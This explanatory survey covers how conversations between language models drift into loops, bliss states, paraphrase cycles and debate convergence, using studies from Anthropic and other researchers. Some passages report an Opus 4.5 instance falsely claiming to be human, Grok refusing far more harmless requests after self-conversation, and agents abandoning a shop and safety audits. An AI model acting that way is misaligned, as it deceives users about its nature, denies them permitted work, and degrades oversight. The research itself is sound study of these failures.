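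An explicit ban delayed this tendency but didn't remove it. In a further test, the system prompt told GPT-5.2 to talk as a person would and not to design frameworks, number versions, write code or use decision trees. The conversation began normally, with remarks about being busy but not satisfied. By turn 22, GPT-5.2 had produced a branching decision procedure. When the prompt also gave climbing as a topic, the conversation stayed on climbing in all three runs, though in unusually technical detail. Adding a topic seems to have helped more than the ban alone.

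A reader of the February post measured repetition by compressing the saved conversations, since repetitive text compresses better. The files for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 shrank about 11- or 12-fold, those for Llama 3.3 70B shrank 34-fold, and those for Trinity Large, an open model from Arcee AI, shrank 57-fold. Files from conversations between two different models shrank only three- or fourfold, which suggests more variety when the partner is not a copy. These figures are only a rough guide because the files may differ in other ways.

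The February results are exploratory and rest on few conversations per model. One reader also doubted the system prompt in the Opus 4.5 runs, because both instances seemed to know from the start that they were talking to an AI.

### Why the conversations end where they do

Most conversations would stall whatever the models' character, because nothing new enters the conversation and the software requires each side to reply even when neither has anything left to say. This does not explain why one pair ends up writing Sanskrit and another ends up writing project plans.

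Scott Alexander's theory, in Astral Codex Ten, is that a slight bias accumulates over a conversation, and that the bias comes from Claude's character. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious. In his account, Claude took on the character of the sort of person who has those traits, "kind of a hippie", including an interest in consciousness. If he is right, the way these conversations end should exaggerate a tendency faintly visible in ordinary use, and should change when the character changes. Mythos Preview's farewells and GPT-5.2's planning are both consistent with this.

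The theory fits the early part of Opus 4's conversations less well. In the sample transcripts, one copy already asks in the first message what it is like to be an AI, which is a strong response to an unusual situation before anything has had time to accumulate. The sequence of phases is also hard to explain. If copies keep exaggerating each other's enthusiasm, the conversation should become more and more manic, but it calms down and ends in near silence. Clara Collier raised this objection in the interview with Bowman and Fish. Fish agreed that a simple extrapolation from the early turns would predict ever deeper philosophy, and he found the phase changes interesting for that reason. Earlier in the interview, Bowman had said that Alexander's account felt "about right".

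The theory can still be right if something other than enthusiasm is growing. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* suggests four candidates: simplicity, self-reference, confidence, and resistance to contradiction. If each message is slightly simpler than the last, the conversation will reach "everything is one", then an emoji, then nothing. That accounts for the calm ending and for the emoji exchanges of Opus 4.6. But GPT-5.2's procedures become more elaborate, so conversations do not always grow simpler. With four candidates, it is also easy to find one that fits after the fact.

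In the essay *The Void*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different account, arguing that developers never properly defined the assistant character. As the interviewer summarised it for Bowman and Fish, the character began as science fiction written for AI safety research, and the model fills the gaps with patterns from human text, from its later training and from guesses about what such a character would be like. If so, two AIs with no instructions should talk about whatever people have imagined AIs talk about, which would explain why consciousness comes up in the first message.

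If this account is right, the behaviour should also change as the available writing about AI changes. Bowman believes that descriptions of Claude behaving in undesirable ways help cause that behaviour. If so, published transcripts of the bliss state should have made it more common. By Anthropic's count, it disappeared from Claude while those transcripts were circulating, although other changes in training could have outweighed their influence. The account also doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.2, which was presumably trained on much of the same writing, tends to draw up plans instead.

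Drift does not require the label "AI". When aryaj and colleagues had one of two Grok instances play a human user, the conversation began with a question about spreadsheets. Several turns later, it was all increasingly frantic capitals about fantasy football and a video game.

Preference training may be a more specific source of the bias. If judges reward warmth and agreement, a model learns to answer thanks with thanks, and when two copies talk, nothing prompts either copy to stop. Bowman and Fish lean towards a similar explanation. Bowman says that fine-tuning teaches models to take conversations in a "more warm, curious, open-hearted direction", and that 50 repetitions turn this into mantras. This explains the phase of mutual gratitude better than the other theories, but it doesn't explain the topic of the conversations.

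On this view, expressions of admiration should increase most in the models whose conversations end in bliss. Ko and Geiping's measurements allow a rough check. Between the early and late parts of the conversation, their admiration score rose from 0.059 to 0.213 for Gemini Flash Lite and from 0.026 to 0.136 for Qwen 3.5. It rose less for GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku, and fell slightly for Grok 4.1. Of these five model families, Gemini and Qwen are also the two whose small or open models reached bliss in Lopez-Sola and colleagues' tests. This match is only weak evidence, because with five families it would occur by chance one time in ten, and the two studies used different model versions.

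Some evidence contradicts a simple version of this theory. In the February experiments, copies of OLMo repeated stock assistant phrases before preference training and wrote fiction and programming tutorials after it. At least in that model, preference training made the conversations more varied. The conversations became meditative only during a later stage of reinforcement learning.

The starting prompt may also be partly responsible for the effect. A reader of *models have some pretty funny attractor states* complained that phrases such as "Explore freely" sound vaguely hippie-ish, and proposed a clinical instruction to reply in a loop as part of a test. If the prompt were the main cause, neutral wording should remove the effect, and the same wording should affect different models similarly.

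The evidence is mostly against that. In the study by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite received the same prompt, but their conversations ended differently. Opus 4 reached bliss in 13% of audits that had a definite task. Bowman tried to steer Claude towards the apocalyptic prophecies common in the "infinite backrooms", conversations between Claude instances that hobbyists publish online. He got almost none, and the bliss state kept appearing instead. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* describes a weekend experiment in which two Claudes that began with only "Hello there." still ended up exchanging endless goodbyes. But nobody has reported a large comparison of neutral and inviting prompts, and the disagreement over Sonnet 4.5 suggests that wording has a small effect.

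Some people have wondered whether the models simply like the state. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 its own transcripts, it described them as positive and joyous. In the discussion under *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, the post's author replied that calling a state joyous is not the same as steering towards it. The author added that Opus 4 ranks practical tasks highly when it can choose, such as writing a guide to building a cheap water filter, so if preference drives these conversations, it is unclear why the copies don't do that instead. The seven-turn conversations are stronger evidence against a preference, because Opus 4 could end them and usually did so before the bliss began.

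The most plausible account combines these explanations. The prompt and the presence of another AI shape the opening, trained habits steer the conversation, and the lack of a way to end it keeps it going long enough for those habits to dominate. Existing data cannot show how much each factor contributes. As Bowman noted, generations of Claude differ in pretraining, data and fine-tuning all at once, so comparing them is far from a controlled experiment. Comparing two models that differed only in the reward for warmth would be far more informative.

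### Loops among agents with work to do

Similar loops have occurred in systems that people set up for other purposes. In Project Vend, Anthropic had AI agents run a small shop, with one as shopkeeper and another as its manager. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had chatted through the night and drifted into talk of eternal transcendence. The agents had a business to run, but few customers interrupted them at night. The situation resembles the model in which a person's turns halve a deviation, since without a person the agents respond only to each other.

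*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that could act on their own over long periods, includes an exchange between two agents that lasted nine days. A closed loop forms without anyone designing it when each agent treats an incoming message as something to answer and neither has a rule for stopping.

In a more deliberate test, aryaj and colleagues set up an imitation of Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post, and let Claude agents reply to each other in its threads. After about 20 turns, the agents were discussing consciousness and describing their own conversation as the cosmos learning to think.

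Most of these endings are harmless because nothing depends on them. Two instances that exchange turtles or praise have no tools to misuse and nobody to mislead, so they waste only computation. The same drift matters more when someone is waiting for a result. An agent that stops running its shop has failed at its job, and when an audit turns into poetry, the auditors learn little about how the model would have handled a dangerous request.

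A more serious lapse occurred in one self-conversation, when an instance of Claude Opus 4.5 produced what appears to be the marker that opens a user's turn, then claimed to be a human facilitator who had been on the other side all along. When aryaj continued the conversation and asked whether it had been a human, the model said yes, and it admitted to being Claude only when he told it to answer directly. Anthropic's guidelines tell Claude not to claim to be human when someone sincerely asks, so the self-conversation had weakened Claude's adherence to a rule that matters to people, at least for a few turns.

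A long self-conversation can also change how a model answers afterwards. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave each model 300 harmful requests with a finished conversation in its context. The share of safe responses rose in every model that had room to improve, and it rose more after conversations that had ended in bliss. The spiritual content may contribute little, though, because the bliss conversations came mainly from different models than the others did, and a conversation about arithmetic also made harmful answers rarer on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

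The change was sometimes for the worse. After talking to itself, Grok 4.3 refused about six times as many harmless requests as before, whether or not the conversation had reached bliss. A developer who tested Grok only in fresh conversations would have missed the increase.

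## Texts passed down a chain of models

In a self-conversation, topic, tone and wording all change at once, and each model sees everything that came before. The children's game of telephone is a simpler closed loop. Each player whispers the message to the next, and at the end everyone compares the last version with the first. Psychologists have used the game as an experiment since the 1930s, and researchers now run it with language models.

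### The telephone game

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had a model read a text, follow an instruction and pass on the result. The next model saw only that result and the same instruction. The instruction was either "rephrase" (keep the meaning but change the words), "take inspiration" (write a new text) or "continue" (write what comes next). Six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, started from 20 human-written texts. With five chains per text and 50 steps per chain, each model produced 5,000 texts for each instruction.

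One starting text was a furious comment about the Vietnam War, addressed to someone the writer calls ignorant and arrogant. After GPT-3.5 rephrased it 50 times, it was a civil note ending a friendship. After 50 continuations, it was a loving farewell to a friend who had died.

Software scored every text on four properties. Toxicity is a classifier's probability, from 0 to 1, that the text is rude or disrespectful. Positivity runs from −1 to 1. Difficulty is roughly the number of years of schooling a reader needs, and length is the number of characters. To estimate how strongly a chain pulls texts towards one value, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property after 50 steps from its value in the original:

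$$p_{50} = I + s\,p_0, \qquad \text{strength} = 1 - s, \qquad \text{position} = \frac{I}{1-s}$$

The chain preserves differences between the original texts when the slope $s$ is near 1 and mostly erases them when $s$ is near 0. The position is the value a chain would leave unchanged. With $I = 0.3$ and $s = 0.4$, for example, the position is 0.5 and the strength is 0.6. A text that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.66, and one that starts at 0.1 ends at 0.34.

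Attraction was stronger under open-ended instructions than under constrained ones. Its strength was 0.22 to 0.42 higher for "continue" than for "rephrase" (a 95% credible interval), with "take inspiration" in between. Because these instructions also differ in other ways, Perez and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B for new texts with changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". For every property except length, attraction increased with the amount of change allowed. This is consistent with Claude Opus 4 reaching spiritual bliss far more often without a task than with one.

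Attraction was also 0.24 to 0.47 stronger for toxicity than for length, and toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. Texts settled at a positivity about 0.3 higher under the two open-ended instructions than under "rephrase".

A weakness of the measure is that it shows how little a chain's final value depends on its starting value, but not how closely the chains agree at the end. If the final values were scattered at random, the slope would be 0 and the strength would be 1, the maximum. With the two Llama models, positivity split into two peaks, and a straight line can place the "attractor" between them, where there are few texts. Perez and colleagues found an attractor in every condition, but any slope between −1 and 1 produces one. Better evidence for attractors is that lines fitted to the first ten steps roughly predicted where the texts would be after 50.

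Scores after one step often predicted later scores poorly. In one set of chains, Mistral 7B wrote less toxic text than Llama 3 8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama's text was much less toxic. Perez and colleagues conclude that training and testing on single replies cannot align models for long interactions. Their toxicity result also supports a less pessimistic reading, since repetition moved the texts towards the harmlessness developers want. But it also damaged the message, as the angry comment shows.

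Other chains lose content in ways readers may not notice. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that when models repeatedly rewrite their own text, distortions of expressed certainty build up mostly towards more certainty. Shifts towards less certainty stayed flat, below 15% for four of the five models. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people found texts that had gone through 100 passes between models more polished and credible than the originals, although the texts conveyed facts less well, covered fewer points of view and had less emotional effect. A judge comparing the two versions in preference training might well choose the degraded one.

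### Why a chain forgets its start

Each text in these chains depends only on the one before it, so *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) models repeated rewriting as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) applied the well-developed theory of Markov chains to people who learn a language from each other.

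In Griffiths and Kalish's set-up, a learner receives data $d$ from the previous learner, adopts a hypothesis $h$ about what produced the data, and produces new data for the next learner. Every learner starts with the same prior $P(h)$, the probability it assigns to each hypothesis before seeing any data. Griffiths and Kalish include in the prior anything that makes a hypothesis easier to adopt, even if it isn't a belief in the ordinary sense. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give the posterior, $P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(h)$.

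Suppose each learner draws its hypothesis at random from the posterior. Then the chain converges to the prior, whatever the first learner believed. To see why the prior is a resting point, suppose that one learner's hypothesis already follows it. The next learner's hypothesis then has the distribution

$$\sum_d P(h \mid d) \sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h') = \sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h)$$

which is the prior again. The general theory of Markov chains supplies the rest: a chain approaches its resting distribution from any start, provided that it can get from every state to every other and does not cycle among them in a fixed order.

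Here is an example with two hypotheses. Each learner believes that a story is either cheerful, with prior 0.6, or sad, with prior 0.4, and passes on one sentence that matches this belief 90% of the time. The first learner believes the story is sad. With probability 0.9 the second learner receives a sad sentence, and then adopts "cheerful" with probability

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.4} \approx 0.143$$

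With probability 0.1 the sentence is cheerful, and the same calculation gives 0.931. Altogether, the second learner switches to "cheerful" with probability 0.9 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 0.931 ≈ 0.222. A switch in the other direction has probability 0.148. After $n$ steps, the probability of "cheerful" is

$$0.6\,(1 - 0.631^{\,n})$$

This is 0.54 after five steps and 0.594 after ten. A chain that starts with a cheerful learner is at 0.604 after ten, so by then the starting learner makes almost no difference.

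The learners' preference for cheerful stories stayed at 60 to 40 throughout the chain. The result depended mostly on the first learner's belief after one step, but mostly on the shared preference after ten. The gain is 0.631, so each step multiplies the distance from the prior by that amount. A chain can therefore drift far from its starting text even when no learner exaggerates what it receives.

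### When learners exaggerate the prior

The result changes if learners always choose the most likely hypothesis. In the example, such a learner believes whatever the sentence suggests, because 90% reliable evidence outweighs a 60:40 prior. The learner is wrong one time in ten in either direction, so the chain ends up cheerful half the time and the prior has no effect.

Suppose that half the sentences fit both kinds of story equally well. After one of these ambiguous sentences, a learner who samples from the posterior chooses "cheerful" 60% of the time, but one who picks the most likely hypothesis chooses it every time. The table gives the long-run probability of "cheerful". The middle row is for a learner who squares the posterior probabilities and rescales them before sampling.

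| How the learner chooses | Every sentence informative | Half the sentences ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the posterior | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Samples from the squared posterior | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Picks the likeliest hypothesis | 0.50 | 0.92 |

The 0.92 would be the same if the prior were 0.51, so a bias of one percentage point could determine the outcome of nearly every chain. If informative sentences were less than 60% reliable, learners with the original prior would ignore the evidence and choose "cheerful" every time. *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* uses this kind of effect to argue that weak biases in individual learners can produce strong universal features of language. Ambiguity might also help explain the telephone results. An instruction to continue a text leaves more undecided than an instruction to rephrase it, and the model's own biases can determine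 the rest.

A language model's temperature setting partly determines which kind of learner it resembles. Before drawing a token, software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results. At $T = 1$, the model samples from its own distribution, and as $T$ approaches 0, it comes to always pick the most likely token. A 60:40 preference becomes 62:38 at 0.8, the setting in the main telephone experiment, and 69:31 at 0.5. Ordinary use therefore falls between the two kinds of learner, though usually closer to sampling. The comparison is loose because temperature acts on single tokens, while the theorem is about whole hypotheses.

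Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tested the sampling case with GPT-4 at temperature 1. They told it a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and GPT-4 predicted again. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each of several such questions, and the answers settled within 1 to 11 steps. In a coin-flipping version, chains that began with a 30, 50 or 70% chance of heads spread towards 0 and 100%, as they do with people.

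This supports treating a model at temperature 1 as a sampler, but only for simple estimates where an outside program supplied the data between steps. Zhu and Griffiths warn that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, but the general pattern may not require ideal learners. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites work in which learners that adjust gradually, as neural networks do, show similar dynamics. It also cites experiments in which chains produced degenerate languages when learners only had to pass the language on, and structured ones when they also had to communicate with it. Two models talking without a purpose are in the same position as the learners who only had to pass the language on.

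### Paraphrases that alternate

The theorem does not cover chains that cycle among states in a fixed order, and language models can come close to this behavior. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase sentences for 15 rounds. Each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier. For example, GPT-4o-mini alternated, with small variations, between calling the filibuster a "safeguard" that prevents something and a "protection" that stops it.

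Wang and colleagues measured this two-step cycling with edit distance, the share of characters that must change to turn one text into another. Their score is 1 minus the average edit distance between each paraphrase and the one from two rounds earlier, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. On English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. On longer texts, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.80, so versions two rounds apart differed by 20% on average, whereas a single paraphrase typically changed 68% of the text.

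The paraphrasing instruction helps to explain the cycle. A paraphrase has to differ from its input, so the model cannot repeat its most likely wording. It can switch to the second most likely, and at the next step the first is available again. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and required a text different from both, the cycle lengthened to three steps. Other reversible tasks, such as translating back and forth or polishing a text, also produced two-step cycles.

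The cycle persisted when four different models took turns, which suggests that they tend to produce similar wordings. It also persisted as the temperature rose, until the text became nonsense. Editing 5% of the text after each round lowered the score only modestly, from 0.77 to 0.73 when the edits replaced words with synonyms and to 0.62 when they swapped words around.

Wang and colleagues' selection method makes these cycles stronger than they would be in ordinary use. At each round, the model wrote ten candidates and the researchers kept the most probable one, which is close to always picking the model's most likely output. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle.

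Repeated paraphrasing can therefore look stable by one measure and unstable by another. In the telephone study, the instruction to "rephrase" preserved much of the original's tone, while here the same kind of instruction quickly narrowed the wording to a few variants. A developer who monitored only the meaning would see little change.

### Loops without preference training

All the models in these paraphrasing tests had instruction tuning, and most or all had preference training too, so the experiments cannot show whether preference training causes the loops. The most useful comparison is with base models, which are trained only to continue text. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two base models, Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B, with no system prompt or instruction. One model continued a seed sentence,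 the other continued the first model's output, and they alternated for 50 steps.

Of 50 such exchanges, 35 became repetitive. One began with a remark about train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and then listed places the narrator likes to go (the local grocery store, the local pharmacy, the local post office), introducing each with the same words. Once a phrase started to repeat, both models usually kept reproducing it until the end. The other 15 never settled into a loop, though some jumped abruptly to computer code or lists of numbers.

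Models can loop without preference training. A model trained only to predict text learns that repeated phrases tend to continue, as they do in lists and refrains. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that models tend to repeat preceding sentences and that the repetition reinforces itself. In Markov chain terms, a repeated phrase is close to an absorbing state, which the chain can enter but not leave.

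However, the set-up made repetition likely. Each model wrote at most 50 tokens and saw only the other's last output, so after one repetitive message it had nothing else to continue. The temperature of 0.7 also favoured likely continuations. Maiti and colleagues did not run preference-trained versions of the same models, so their result cannot show whether such training makes loops more or less common. In the earlier tests with OLMo, preference training made self-conversations more varied.

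Further training seems to influence where chains settle. Perez and colleagues compared the base versions of Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B with the versions trained to follow instructions. Chains of the trained versions settled on shorter and more difficult texts. They were also drawn more strongly towards low toxicity and less strongly towards one level of difficulty. But the levels of toxicity and positivity they settled at hardly changed, so even the drift towards harmless text comes partly from pretraining. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of preference training from those of instruction tuning.

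These results weaken the idea that preference training creates the loops, since base models fall into them without it. Preference training could still leave conversations between models unconstrained, because scoring single replies does little to remove the loops. It may also determine whether two models end up exchanging gratitude, project plans or symbols.

### How much outside text it takes to break a loop

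A person who joins a conversation between models adds new text to it. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) measured how much new text it takes to change where a loop ends. The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini in 30-step loops. Kaplanski inserted a passage partway through, grouped the final texts by similarity of meaning, and compared each run with a twin that had no insertion.

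In the first kind of loop, the software adds each output to a growing text. When neither run in a pair received an insertion, 35% of pairs still ended in different groups because the model samples at random. With an insertion of about 40 tokens, or two sentences, that share rose to half, an increase of about 15 percentage points. The increase reached 32 points at 400 tokens, the longest insertion in that comparison.

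Lasting change was harder to produce and depended on how much of the text the software kept. The table shows the share of runs in which the insertion moved the loop to a new group and the change was still visible at the end.

| State at the end of the run | Software keeps the last 12,000 characters | Software keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the original group | 36% with 400 tokens | about 50% with 400 tokens, 75–80% with 1,500 |
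| In the group it first moved to | about 16% with up to 400 tokens | about 50% with 1,500 tokens |

With the shorter memory, the inserted passage had usually dropped out of the context before the run ended, and many loops returned to their earlier state. An interruption can therefore appear to work at first and fail later, even though the model hasn't changed.

In the second kind of loop, each output replaces the previous text, as in the telephone game. Almost any insertion changed the final state here, because the inserted passage became the whole of the next input. When Kaplanski showed the same model the passage for one step without letting it overwrite the text, only 12 to 32% of runs switched, so most of the apparent fragility came from the software around the model.

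These figures are only a rough guide to what a human participant could do. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, though Kaplanski repeated some of the work on GPT-4.1 nano. The insertions in the main tests imitated the surrounding text, whereas a person would probably change the subject or ask for something. When the software kept everything, long insertions that repeated one passage permanently moved 54 to 58% of loops out of their original group, while those made of different passages moved 74 to 79%. Varied material may therefore break a loop more reliably than a repeated reminder.

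## Debates between different models, and whether a steady character resists the pull

Two copies of a model share the same habits, so neither is likely to correct the other, but two different models might. Ko and Geiping tested this by having models debate 20 public controversies, including the death penalty, free college, school uniforms and Pokémon Go. The system prompt placed both models in an online forum and told each one that it "intrinsically" believed one side. Each debate opened with a neutral remark on the topic, then ran for 20 turns without human involvement.

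Six models debated one another in every pairing: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Grok 4.1, Qwen 3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. A seventh, GPT-4.1 nano, debated only GPT-4o mini. The models also debated copies of themselves, which Ko and Geiping call self-play, although it involves no training. They use these debates to show where a model ends up when no other model influences it.

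In many of the debates, the models soon stopped debating. An AI judge rated each message's agreement with the previous one on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three. Rebuttals fell from 16% of the arguments to 6%. In one exchange about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite, a smaller version of Gemini, ended by repeatedly telling each other how inspiring their commitment was. Grok agreed least and kept arguing longest.

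### Where a model goes on its own

To compare how debates ended, Ko and Geiping converted every message into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They subtracted each topic's average so that they could compare a debate about zoos with one about tuition fees. A debate's endpoint is the position of its final message.

Their separation score compares the distance to the nearest other model with the model's own spread:

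$$S(A) = \min_{B \neq A} \frac{d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

$W(A)$ is the average squared distance of model A's endpoints from their centre, and $d^2(A,B)$ is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and one of B. Every model scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping conclude that each model has its own region.

But no model could have scored below 1. $d^2(A,B)$ equals $W(A)$ plus the average squared distance of B's endpoints from A's centre, so the score is always 1 plus a non-negative term. Two models with the same distribution of endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models in this comparison scored below 2. For all four, the nearest neighbour was Gemini Flash, whose endpoints form a tight cluster within the other model's wider spread. The eighth model, Claude Opus 4.5, debated only itself, for 10 turns.

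Other evidence for separate regions is sounder, though it shows that they overlap a lot. Ko and Geiping grouped the endpoints by model and got only 0.066 on a standard clustering score that runs from −1 to 1, but shuffling the labels at random almost never produced a score as high. The regions are also broad. For five of the eight models, messages on different topics were further apart at the end of the debates than at the start.

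Two controls support the idea that where a debate ends depends on the model. When both copies received a neutral role instead of opposing ones, different models still ended in different regions. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, each model ended in a similar place each time.

### Who moves towards whom

For a mixed pair, let $s_A$ be model A's endpoint when it debates itself on a topic, and $m_{A|B}$ its endpoint on the same topic when it debates B. The partnerward pull on A is the fraction of the way it has moved from its own usual endpoint towards B's:

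$$\alpha_{A|B} = \frac{(m_{A|B} - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}$$

Two further measures describe the pair. Dominance compares the two pulls, and contraction is the fraction by which the distance between the models has shrunk:

$$\Delta_{A \succ B} = \alpha_{B|A} - \alpha_{A|B}, \qquad C_{AB} = 1 - \frac{\lVert m_{A|B} - m_{B|A}\rVert}{\lVert s_A - s_B\rVert}$$

Suppose all the endpoints lie on a line, with A's usual endpoint at 0 and B's at 10. If A finishes a joint debate at 2 and B finishes at 5, the pull on A is 0.2 and the pull on B is 0.5. A's dominance is 0.3, and the contraction is 70%.

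Contraction averaged 23.6% in the real debates. It was strongest between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano (68%), while Grok and Gemini Flash did not converge (−1%). Some contraction would occur even if neither model influenced the other's style, because the last two messages of a real debate come from the same conversation, while the reference endpoints come from separate ones.

The pull also needs a baseline, because chance variation can count as pull. If one of a model's same-model debates happened to end at an unusual point, a rerun would probably end nearer the middle, and the partner's endpoint probably lies in that direction too. This effect has an upper limit. If a model's endpoints varied as much between reruns as between topics, its expected pull with no influence from the partner would be roughly $W(A)/d^2(A,B)$, which is never more than $1/S(A)$. The table compares this limit with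 the pull that Ko and Geiping measured.

| Model | Separation score | Measured pull | Most that chance variation would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

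Gemini Flash most clearly gives way, since its pull is more than twice the limit. GPT-4.1 nano has the highest pull, and Ko and Geiping call it especially malleable, but much of its score could be chance variation and it had only one partner, GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini's dominance over it was 0.36, and the difference in spread between the two models could explain up to 0.35 of that.

Claude Haiku's resistance is better established. It had the lowest pull, and its dominance was 0.54 over Nemotron, 0.51 over GPT-4o mini, 0.48 over Gemini Flash and 0.26 over Grok. Haiku's endpoints vary more than those of GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash, so chance would have tilted the scores towards those two. Its lead over Qwen was only 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. The ranking of other pairs is less certain. The apparent leader changed in 7 of 17 comparisons when Ko and Geiping averaged positions over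 all topics before comparing them, instead of comparing topic by topic.

### Why Haiku leads

In the transcripts, Haiku seems to influence its partners by commenting on the conversation itself. This commentary grew from 7% of its arguments in the first three turns to 48% in the last three. Its partners' share was 15 percentage points higher than when they debated themselves, and no other model raised its partners' share by more than 4 points.

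In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two models had tested their agreement or were only reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised the question as a "critical metacognitive insight" and began to analyse the conversation too. Such comments are hard to ignore because any direct answer to them is also about the conversation, whereas a model can answer an argument about phones with another argument about phones.

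GPT-4.1 nano's habits would have the opposite effect. In one debate with itself, its late messages were near-identical paraphrases of a single passage about students and responsibility. A model that mostly rephrases what it receives gives its partner little to react to, and its own messages will follow the partner's. This could plausibly explain GPT-4.1 nano's high pull, but there is little evidence for it.

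Haiku also mostly discussed the conversation itself when Anthropic let two copies talk freely, so it does this with or without a debate. However, a model can resist its partner and still drift from its starting character. Haiku's commentary on the conversation took up far more of its messages at the end of a debate than at the beginning, whichever model was influencing the other more.

Distance between embeddings does not measure harm. Gemini's new focus on whether an agreement was sound might have improved the debate, and two models could agree on something dangerous without changing their style. Twenty turns are also too few to show whether these endpoints are final.

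Opinions followed a different pattern from style. After each turn, the models rated their support for statements about the topic from 1 to 5. Gemini, Qwen and the GPT models tended to move towards neutral whichever side they were assigned, and GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it. Grok kept an extreme position. When two copies of a model had neutral roles, they settled at a level typical of that model but did not push each other to extremes. So for opinions, these debates offer little support for the premise that each reply strengthens what was in the previous message.

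### The case for a steady character

People who expect good behaviour to carry over to conversations between models can accept that models pick up each other's style, because their argument is about character. They argue that a model trained to predict text has learned to continue the words of many characters, and that characters tend to be consistent. A patient tutor in a novel, for example, is patient with a child, a rival and a talking animal. If preference training selects one such character, instead of teaching a separate response to each kind of message, the model will treat AI partners as that character would, without needing training on conversations with them.

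This explains how training on a limited set of prompts can improve behaviour on very different ones. It also predicts that a model has an internal representation of its character that is independent of any particular conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues looked for such a representation in the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They told each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester, ghost and hive, and asked it the same 240 questions in each. The questions were ones that different characters would answer differently, for example how they view people who take credit for others' work. For each role, the researchers averaged the model's activations, the numbers that its network computes while it writes. They did the same for the model's ordinary assistant replies. The axis is the difference between the two averages:

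$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

A reply's position on the axis is the projection $\langle h, v\rangle$ of its activations $h$ onto this direction. Consultants, reviewers and analysts lie near the assistant's end, and ghosts, hermits and bards near the other. The direction closely matches the main dimension along which the roles differ, which ordered them almost identically in all three models.

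Adding or subtracting the direction while a model writes changes its behaviour. When Lu and colleagues pushed models away from the assistant's end, the models became more likely to claim another identity. Qwen, told to act as an economist, normally described itself as a language model from Alibaba, but with the push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. A stronger push made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose. This resembles the later stages of the "bliss" conversations, although Lu and colleagues did not study assistants talking to each other.

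The axis seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. The researchers took it from the assistant versions of Gemma and Llama and applied it to the base models, which they asked to complete the sentence "My job is to". Pushing the base models towards the assistant end of the axis produced more completions that described therapists and consultants, and fewer that described people with a religious purpose. This supports the first step of the argument, that training builds the assistant largely out of characters the model already knows.

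### How firmly the character holds

The second step is that the character lasts. Persona drift is a model's gradual departure, during a long conversation, from the character it was trained to have. An early result seems to count against stability, but it concerned characters described in the system prompt. Ko and Geiping report that Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds when copies of Llama 2 70B talked to each other. Li and colleagues attributed the drift to weakening attention to the prompt as the conversation grew. A trained character is part of the network's weights, so it cannot lose influence in this way.

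*The Assistant Axis* shows that a trained character can drift too. As described earlier, all three assistants drifted during talk of emotional problems or the nature of AI, and they did so whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user. Lu and colleagues conclude that training moves models towards the assistant's region but "only loosely tethers them to it".

The drift depended more on the subject than on which model played the user, so the result gives no sign that the character fails merely because the partner is an AI. But many pairs of assistants discuss the nature of AI when nobody gives them a task, and that is one of the subjects associated with drift.

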